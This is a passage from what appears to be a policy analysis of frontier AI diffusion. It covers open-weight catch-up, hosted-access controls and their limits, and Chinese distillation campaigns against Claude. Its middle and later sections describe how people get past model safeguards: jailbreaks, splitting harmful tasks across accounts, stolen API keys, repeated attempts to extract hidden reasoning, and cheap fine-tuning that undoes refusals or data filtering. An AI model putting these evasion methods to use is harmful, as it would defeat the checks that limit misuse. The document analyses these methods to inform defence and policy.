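Other measurements conflict on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The 17-benchmark analysis found that it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that the lag in cyber skills shrank up to mid-2026 and then held steady. These results could differ because closed models jump ahead and open models then catch up, in a repeating cycle. The gap in points is widest on the day a leader jumps ahead, while the lag in months peaks just before the open models catch up, so evaluators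 who look at different moments will see different trends. Closed models have also kept improving. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and we can't predict from the lags above when an open model will reach that score.

### When a frontier model fits on a home computer

A model that anyone can download may still be too large for most people's machines. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A top gaming card of 2025 has 32 gigabytes of memory. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. An attacker can rent such chips too, but the rental company then has a record of the customer and some chance of noticing abuse.

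Smaller models later remove even that obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year, faster than the couple of years Helen Toner mentions. If the pattern held for hacking, a model with Mythos Preview's skills would run on a gaming computer by about April 2027. However, Epoch AI measured this before cyber skills jumped in April 2026, and small models may not keep up as well on long attacks as they did on the 2025 tests.

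### How fast a model loses its customers

A company's commercial lead can disappear even faster than its technical one. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales of 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models by changing one line of code. They define a frontier version as one that ranks in the top tenth for capability when it arrives.

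The typical frontier version loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20, not counting the first few weeks, when customers are still adopting it. After a year, about 4% of that share is left. The model still works as well as it did on the first day, because its weights have not changed. Newer models from other companies take about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions take most of the rest. Under another reasonable definition of a frontier version, rivals take about two thirds. These rivals include closed models, so the figures do not measure how quickly open models catch up.

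The economists explain the decline with a simple relation:

rate at which a model loses share = buyers' sensitivity to capability × growth in rivals' capability.

How quickly a frontier version loses share among buyers depends on the work. In programming, its share halves in nine weeks. In role-play, that takes seven months, and in translation the share does not decline, presumably because older models already translate well enough. Attackers may be more like the translation customers, because they only need a model good enough for the attack.

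A model could lose market share without losing income, because the whole market was growing. The typical frontier version still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less on OpenRouter than it had at the start. But OpenRouter grew unusually fast, and its customers are unusually willing to switch. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the fall would have been 67 to 78% if the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue.

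As a rough estimate from these figures, a company that delays a release by 12 weeks can expect to start with about half the share it would otherwise have had, if rivals keep improving at the usual pace. Even a company that expects its model to be dangerous is therefore under strong pressure to release it early.

The same competition makes capable models cheaper to use. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 70% a year, mainly because new models arrive, not because developers cut the prices of old ones. That is a 3.3-fold fall each year, close to the threefold fall assumed earlier for the cost of running a model. At that rate, an attack that costs $1,000 of computing today would cost about $90 in two years.

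## What can a provider prevent by controlling who uses its model?

An open-weight model may match a closed one within months, but until then the closed model's provider decides who gets the capability. It can refuse some customers, give a hospital more access than an unknown customer, and withdraw a service it has already sold. People who believe this control can contain dangerous capabilities argue that a capability does no harm until somebody uses it, and that every use of a hosted model passes through the provider's servers.

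### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI made an early attempt at control in 2019 with GPT-2. The model wrote coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released four versions in stages, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

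The nine months gave OpenAI time to study the smaller versions before it published the larger ones, and gave everyone else time to prepare. Four research groups worked with the model in the meantime. OpenAI's standard agreement with such partners barred them from passing the model on, required a progress report every four weeks, and let the company block a publication on safety grounds.

OpenAI watched public forums and found people discussing misuse but no sign of anyone attempting it. Interest had declined by mid-May. This could mean that the staged release worked, or that GPT-2 wasn't very useful to criminals. A student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University had replicated the model. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group released a similar model in August, three months before OpenAI released its largest. Solaiman and colleagues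 conceded that motivated people could replicate the results even if OpenAI withheld the rest.

In *Structured access*, Toby Shevlane calls the GPT-2 release "selective disclosure", because OpenAI controlled only which information it gave out. A developer can't take information back, and recipients can pass it on. The deeper problem, in his view, is that no level of technical detail allows only good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because the chatbot's answers were often offensive. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it in full.

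Structured access avoids this problem by letting people use a model without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. OpenAI's GPT-3 service was an early example. The company approved applications built on the model, monitored how customers used it and could block those who broke its terms.

Hosting a model lets the provider control who uses it only while the weights stay private. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

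### What a hosted service can do

The table compares a provider's options before and after it publishes a model's weights.

| Control | While the provider hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checking users | It can ask for identification and give trusted users more | Anyone can download a copy |
| Training the model to refuse | Users can only try to get around the refusals | Users can often train the refusals out |
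| Screening requests and answers | A separate filter can block them | Users can run the model without the filter |
| Monitoring and banning | It can keep records and close accounts | It can't see what people do with their copies |
| Repairing a safeguard | One change covers every user | Existing copies keep the fault |
| Withdrawing the model | It can switch the model off | Existing copies still work |

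Most of the screening relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, also describes probes, which look for warning signs in the model's internal calculations and cost very little to run. Depending on what these systems detect, the provider can block an answer, end the session, pass the case to a human reviewer or inform the police.

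An example with invented numbers shows why screening is difficult. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are part of real attacks. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and blocks 2% of the harmless ones will stop 990 harmful requests and about 200,000 harmless ones. The provider can block fewer harmless requests by making the classifier less strict, but then more attacks get through.

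A 1% failure rate is also a serious weakness if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. If the provider closes the account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to about 5%. Banning accounts therefore provides much of the protection, but it fails if the same person can open another account. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers may also divide a harmful task into innocent-looking parts or spread it over several accounts. A provider is more likely to notice these tactics if it knows who its customers are.

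### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied the strictest version of this approach to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were all to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

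Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), though repairs were slower.

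Anthropic then admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. The roughly 200 it had chosen were at most about one in a thousand of these, so restricting access to a few trusted partners keeps out most defenders as well as attackers.

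OpenAI caught up almost immediately. Its GPT-5.5 also appeared in April, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it took over the simulated corporate network "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, as often as Mythos Preview had at first. A newer version of Mythos Preview did better and was the only model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower". Anthropic therefore kept some advantage, but it was no longer the only company whose model had these skills.

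This only partly weakens the case for restriction, because OpenAI also hosts its model, so attackers who wanted to use GPT-5.5 still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. Publishing a model's weights removes that obstacle. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Moonshot published the weights of one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. Anthropic and OpenAI could together restrict access for about seven months, but neither could have done so alone.

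### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic next sold the same model in two forms. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking or sensitive biological work. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

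Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the model's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. A jailbreak, a technique for bypassing the safeguards, tends to unlock only a narrow range of behaviour, so with this wider band blocked, a minor jailbreak will probably unlock something harmless. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, is a more serious danger. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

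Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

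Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted its order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Neither the shutdown nor the new classifier would have worked if the model's weights had been published. But the shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it, and the new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

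The order may also have done little to keep the disputed capability from attackers. Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that the order did not cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that its product was no more dangerous than others. If its tests are right, attackers could still use other models to find these flaws after Fable 5 was switched off.

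The episode also showed that the government, as well as the provider, can decide who uses a model. Anthropic had to promise to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called America's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

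In *Structured access*, Shevlane anticipated the objection that this approach concentrates power, and proposed that governments or independent bodies could set the rules that providers apply. Shevlane adds that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say in how others do. That is a fair reply to the claim that open release is democratic, but it would not reassure a European hospital that depends on a decision in Washington.

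Anthropic has since widened access. In October it replaced the Glasswing arrangement with a programme that offers security professionals three levels of access. By November vetted organisations could buy Mythos 5.2 for $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. Anthropic keeps records of their use for 30 days by default to check for abuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The safeguards on the public version, Fable 5.2, make little difference to ordinary users on one test of scientific research tasks, where it scores 74.6%, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

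### Anthropic's record of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) offers some evidence that the controls work. It describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and extortion. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and in that case somebody tried to copy a model by training on its answers.

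This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't check it against the company's records. Anthropic sells access to these models and would like customers and governments to believe that its safeguards work. It can report only the misuse it detected, and it chose these cases because they were notable or new. People also had little opportunity to misuse the most capable models. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to only about 200 organisations by June, and the public could use Fable 5 for just over two of the nine months.

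Attackers also managed without the best models. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to automate much of its work, from phishing to rebuilding malware that security software had detected. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another case, criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Identity checks do little to stop an attacker who uses a genuine customer's account.

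Strict safeguards on the best model may thus push attackers towards a weaker one that is good enough. That still limits the harm if the weaker model makes them less effective. But each year's weaker models can do more than the previous year's, so if a provider guards only its best model, attackers will gradually be able to do more harm with the others.

### Leaks, theft and secrecy

Controls on customers fail if outsiders can get around them. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and information from an earlier leak helped the group guess where to find the model. According to the report, the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access about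 two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Solaiman and colleagues had noted the same trade-off in 2019. If each of n partners independently has a chance q of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

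1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1%, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. But it matters a great deal what leaks. The chat group reportedly was able to use the model, and Anthropic could stop that by closing the group's route in. If the group had obtained a copy of the weights, nobody could have ended its access.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* described 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report classed attackers partly by their staff and budgets, but AI has since made some of that labour cheaper. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that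 trend. Anthropic found individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. A security level designed to stop a small criminal group in 2024 may therefore no longer stop one, unless the developer's defenders have gained as much from the same models.

A developer could also keep a model for internal use only. Customers then can't misuse or leak it, but employees can still misuse it and someone could still steal it. The public may also learn that the model exists. Fortune reported on Mythos before Anthropic had announced it, after a security lapse left details of the model in a publicly accessible database. Keeping Mythos Preview internal would have stopped Anthropic's partners from using it to search for flaws, but would not have stopped OpenAI from developing GPT-5.5.

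### What a developer can do before publishing weights

Developers who publish weights lose nearly all of these controls, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the model itself. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, or use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge after the main training. Both are weak, because anyone with the weights can often undo them with a few hundred steps of further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that models acquire most of their core knowledge during the main training run, and that researchers have found it hard to remove afterwards. A more durable approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

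*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested data filtering on a language model of 6.9 billion parameters by removing dual-use material, which has both harmless and harmful applications, from its training data. The researchers then acted as attackers and trained the finished model on the missing subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that recovering the lost performance took up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Undoing refusals or unlearning takes far less training.

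Reversing the filter is still cheap. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that one attack takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip, or $50 at $5 an hour. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters, an attack on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $7,000. The attacker also needs a suitable collection of the filtered-out material and enough skill to train a model on it, which may be greater obstacles for a novice than the price.

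Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences as ordinary language models do in text. Biologists usually publish the weights of these models, and someone might use one to help design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

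Filtering had more effect on the larger models. Between the smallest and the largest size, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99% as much for other proteins. But most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, and performance on some others barely changed. Further training on the removed sequences restored the missing performance for $47 to $79, even in the largest model.

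Developers may be able to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical texts out of the training data and adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such texts. Restoring the knowledge to a one-billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* model, the $50 attack would cost about $1,000. Nobody knows whether it would, since the two experiments used different subjects and model sizes.

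A related method concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the network, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run then produces two models. The developer could host the complete model for trusted users and publish the reduced one, much as Anthropic sells Mythos and Fable.

Most leading developers already do some basic filtering of their training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Removing whole documents can discard a lot of useful text, so researchers are trying to filter out individual words or fragments. Even a model trained on well-filtered data may infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless material, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a user can supply the rest in the prompt.

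Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out specialist virology texts and still have a model that most customers want. Hacking is harder to separate from useful work. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities to its general strength in programming and reasoning, and removing the material that teaches those skills would also weaken much of what customers pay for.

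## Does selling access let rivals copy a model from its answers?

A provider that keeps its weights private still gives the model's answers to customers, some of whom may be competitors. A competitor can train its own model on those answers, which is called distillation, and acquire part of a capability without getting the weights. In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of doing this on a very large scale. The companies could count the requests, but nobody has a good measure of how much the developers gained from them.

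### From questions to a student model

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. A developer sends the teacher questions, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. The developer then throws out the bad answers. A program can check a mathematical result against the known solution or run code to see if it works, but another model may have to grade essays and advice. The developer trains the student on the remaining questions and answers.

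This training makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. For an answer of n tokens, the student's error is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where p₁ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's first token, p₂ the probability it gives to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training has raised that probability to 0.8, the same token adds only 0.22. Over millions of tokens, the student picks up the teacher's way of working, such as splitting a problem into steps or checking a result.

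Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that distillation originally meant a more demanding method, in which the student model learns the probabilities the teacher model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gave two words almost equal probability, the student learns that too. Someone who has only the teacher's text sees just the word it produced.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique widely used and legitimate. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it attracts companies short of chips because one expensive query can be used many times, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

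An early example came in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers and translating them with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. They also warned that relying too much on this method, called distillation, could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough.

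### What DeepSeek-R1's students learned

DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. The table gives the scores Ho reports on AIME and MATH, which test mathematics, and GPQA Diamond, which tests science. DeepSeek had used AIME and GPQA Diamond to compare R1 with o1. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token, and R1 has many more parameters in total.

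| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within 3 points of R1 on MATH and within 10 points on the other tests. The smallest scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. It showed little of R1's ability on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would score 25%. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of capabilities.

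The extra training is cheap. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the data for the largest student takes

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations,

about one five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1. Eight H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do it in about three days. Buying the answers would not cost much either. At $40 per million tokens, the price of output from Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2, 4 billion tokens would cost $160,000.

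These sums leave out the largest expense, the student's original training. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen models on ordinary text, so they had plenty of knowledge and some mathematical skill before DeepSeek trained them on R1's answers. DeepSeek also owned the teacher and could use its full reasoning, whereas closed developers try to hide their models' reasoning.

### Why distillation saves several-fold and not tenfold

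Ho estimates how much more computing an ordinary model would have needed in initial training to match the scores of models distilled from R1. It would have needed several times as much on GPQA Diamond and multiple orders of magnitude more on MATH. The size of this gap suggests that distillation passes on some skills much more efficiently than others.

The savings appear smaller for broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so Ho treats the factor of six as an upper limit on what distillation saved. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its larger ones, may have several times fewer parameters. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks.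 The Olmo comparison measures savings in training tokens, while the OpenAI comparison measures savings in parameters. Ho concludes that the savings from distillation are probably several-fold but not tenfold, and presents this as a weak guess.

Narrow skills transfer better because a few hundred thousand examples can cover most of what they require. A large enough set of solved algebra problems will include nearly every useful method many times. No set of that size can cover all of a frontier model's knowledge, and a small student model has less room to store it. Ho notes that OpenAI's mini models often do poorly on questions that require recalling a lot of knowledge. A developer may also choose training examples that resemble well-known benchmarks, which makes the student model's scores overstate its general ability.

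A copied model may gain dangerous skills even if the copier never asked about them. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic described internal research in which training a student model on a frontier model's answers helped produce dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, even when the answers contained little about those subjects. This is plausible if the student already has the relevant facts from its original training and lacks only the reasoning to use them. Anthropic did not say how large the effect was, so outsiders can't judge how serious it is. Anthropic also found that its safeguards do not carry over to the student, so the student's developer would have to build its own.

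Distillation alone is unlikely to give a copier a better model than the leader's. The training rewards the student for matching the teacher's answers, so it provides no information about how to solve problems the teacher can't. Filtering helps a little, because a student that learns only from the teacher's best answers may make fewer careless mistakes. Learning from several teachers could also make a student more rounded than any one of them, and US security agencies allege that Chinese companies try to take the best capabilities of each American model.

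To go further, the student model has to learn from its own trial and error. Ho cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation gives a company a better starting point for that work and, by making it cheaper to catch up, leaves more money for trying to overtake.

### The campaigns against Claude

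On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, most of them MiniMax's. The three companies concentrated on programming, the use of software tools and reasoning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

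Anthropic made the second accusation in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. The company said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

In September Anthropic named seven Chinese companies and gave much higher numbers. Each daily average below is the count divided by the number of days in its period.

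| Disclosed | Company | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given | |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not given | |
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
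| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added. Anthropic gave no count for MiniMax's latest activity or for SenseTime, which it said had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

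DeepSeek used 4 billion tokens to distil R1. To compare the exchanges with that figure, Ho converts them to tokens using Lambert's suggestion of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. MiniMax's exchanges would then contain at least 100 billion tokens, which Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February would contain only 1.5 billion. Alibaba's 151 million would contain 1.5 trillion, far more than anyone is known to need for distillation.

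Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu AI sent Claude over 3 million requests in ten days, most of them to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help design its training systems. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its replies, which also became training data. The number of exchanges therefore doesn't measure how much copying took place, because Chinese companies also used Claude as an engineer and a grader.

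If customers of Kimi or DeepSeek sometimes got Claude's answers, tests run through those companies' own services could overstate how good their models are. This does not affect the official measurements of GLM-5.2, because AISI used other hosting companies and CAISI ran the model on rented chips.

### How the accused and their government replied

Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the June letter. It also had not replied to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's industry research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a common way to compress models. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

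The Chinese government has defended the industry more directly. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' answers could in some cases be intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials replied that distillation was standard practice and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitment, a US official told Reuters. In September, China's Commerce Ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

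Reuters gathered evidence that does not depend on Anthropic by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

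In the documents, the government encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for China's factories, but does not tell companies to distil American models. Reuters' review confirms that Chinese developers use answers from American models and often say so in print, but it does not confirm Anthropic's numbers or its claims of fraud.

### How much of the catching up does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes it as the core of six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". But two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and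 model design.

The American agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek may have used it for later versions, but can't have used it to train the R1 released in January 2025.

The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for less than four weeks in total before K3 appeared in July, because Anthropic had to switch it off for much of June. That was enough time to collect a lot of answers but left little time to train on them. Anthropic's September report describes only Zhipu AI as targeting Fable, though the agencies may have evidence from other sources. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers were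 already pointing out in July that the accusation against K3 lacked evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

The timing of the catch-up doesn't fit neatly with distillation as its main cause. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, estimates the American lead using Epoch AI's capabilities index. The lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to only 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before or soon after late 2024, by which time the agencies say the campaigns had begun. The much larger campaigns that Anthropic counted came in 2026.

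This doesn't clear the companies, since earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed. The American lead might also have grown faster in 2025 without distillation, given how much more computing power American companies had. SCSP itself cautions that benchmark scores can't separate China's own progress from gains from distillation.

Ho's estimate offers a rough way to see why both sides can find support. By the waiting-time formula, if distillation cuts the necessary computing fourfold, it removes

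ln(4) ÷ ln(10) ≈ 60%

of the delay that a tenfold computing gap would cause. If it cuts the computing only twofold, it removes 30%. The first figure would make distillation the largest single factor and the second would make it one factor among several. Ho's "several-fold" favours the higher figure, but the evidence for it is too thin to settle the matter.

Other clues are weaker. Some analysts compare how often models use particular words, looking for signs that one was trained on another's answers. DeepSeek seems, by this method, to have switched from training on OpenAI's answers to training on those of Google's Gemini. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's output. The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without the American models' answers and comparing the results. Only the accused companies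 can do this, and they have little reason to publish a result that shows a large gain.

The accusers have interests too. Anthropic competes with these companies, and customers may think less of a cheaper rival if they believe it is a copy. The accusation also supports chip controls, which Anthropic has long favoured. In February it argued that Chinese progress had made the controls look ineffective, but that much of this progress came from American models. It added that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls also limit copying.

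That last argument is only partly right. A student model with 32 billion active parameters could make one pass through 100 billion tokens of answers in less than a day on about 750 H100s, the threshold in the November computing rule. Chips are a much greater constraint on the initial training before that pass and the reinforcement learning after it. Anthropic's attribution of the campaigns relies partly on account records that only it holds, though it says other companies saw the same actors on their services. SCSP therefore labels the counts as allegations by the provider. The counts may well be accurate, but they cover only what Anthropic's competitors asked for, so they don't show what those competitors learned.

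### Whether countermeasures slow the copying

Anthropic uses classifiers to recognise requests that look like distillation, bans the accounts involved and can require customers it suspects to prove their identity. It also shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful than the full reasoning for training a rival model.

These measures reduce copying but don't stop it. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to get at Claude's full reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but a few worked, and the company used those in a larger campaign. A persistent attacker can get past a good filter in the same way, but someone copying a model has to succeed many times, which gives the provider more chances to notice.

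Zhipu AI's experience is the clearest evidence that safeguards can frustrate a copier. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems but eventually gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to another American company's top model and used Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. GLM-5.3 could still build complete exploits on its own when it came out. A provider that protects its best model may therefore only send copiers to the least protected model that is good enough, as happened with attackers.

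Withholding a model from the public protects it better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. But restricting Mythos 5 did not stop Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro from matching it on AISI's simulated networks within months. If the American agencies are right, Moonshot may have learned from Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. If they are wrong, Moonshot reached that level without copying either version.

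Copying may have become harder late in 2026. Zhipu AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5 partly because it had trouble distilling American models, which is consistent with Anthropic's account of Zhipu's failure with Fable. But the delay had other causes, and the model was at most a few weeks late when Reuters reported the delay.
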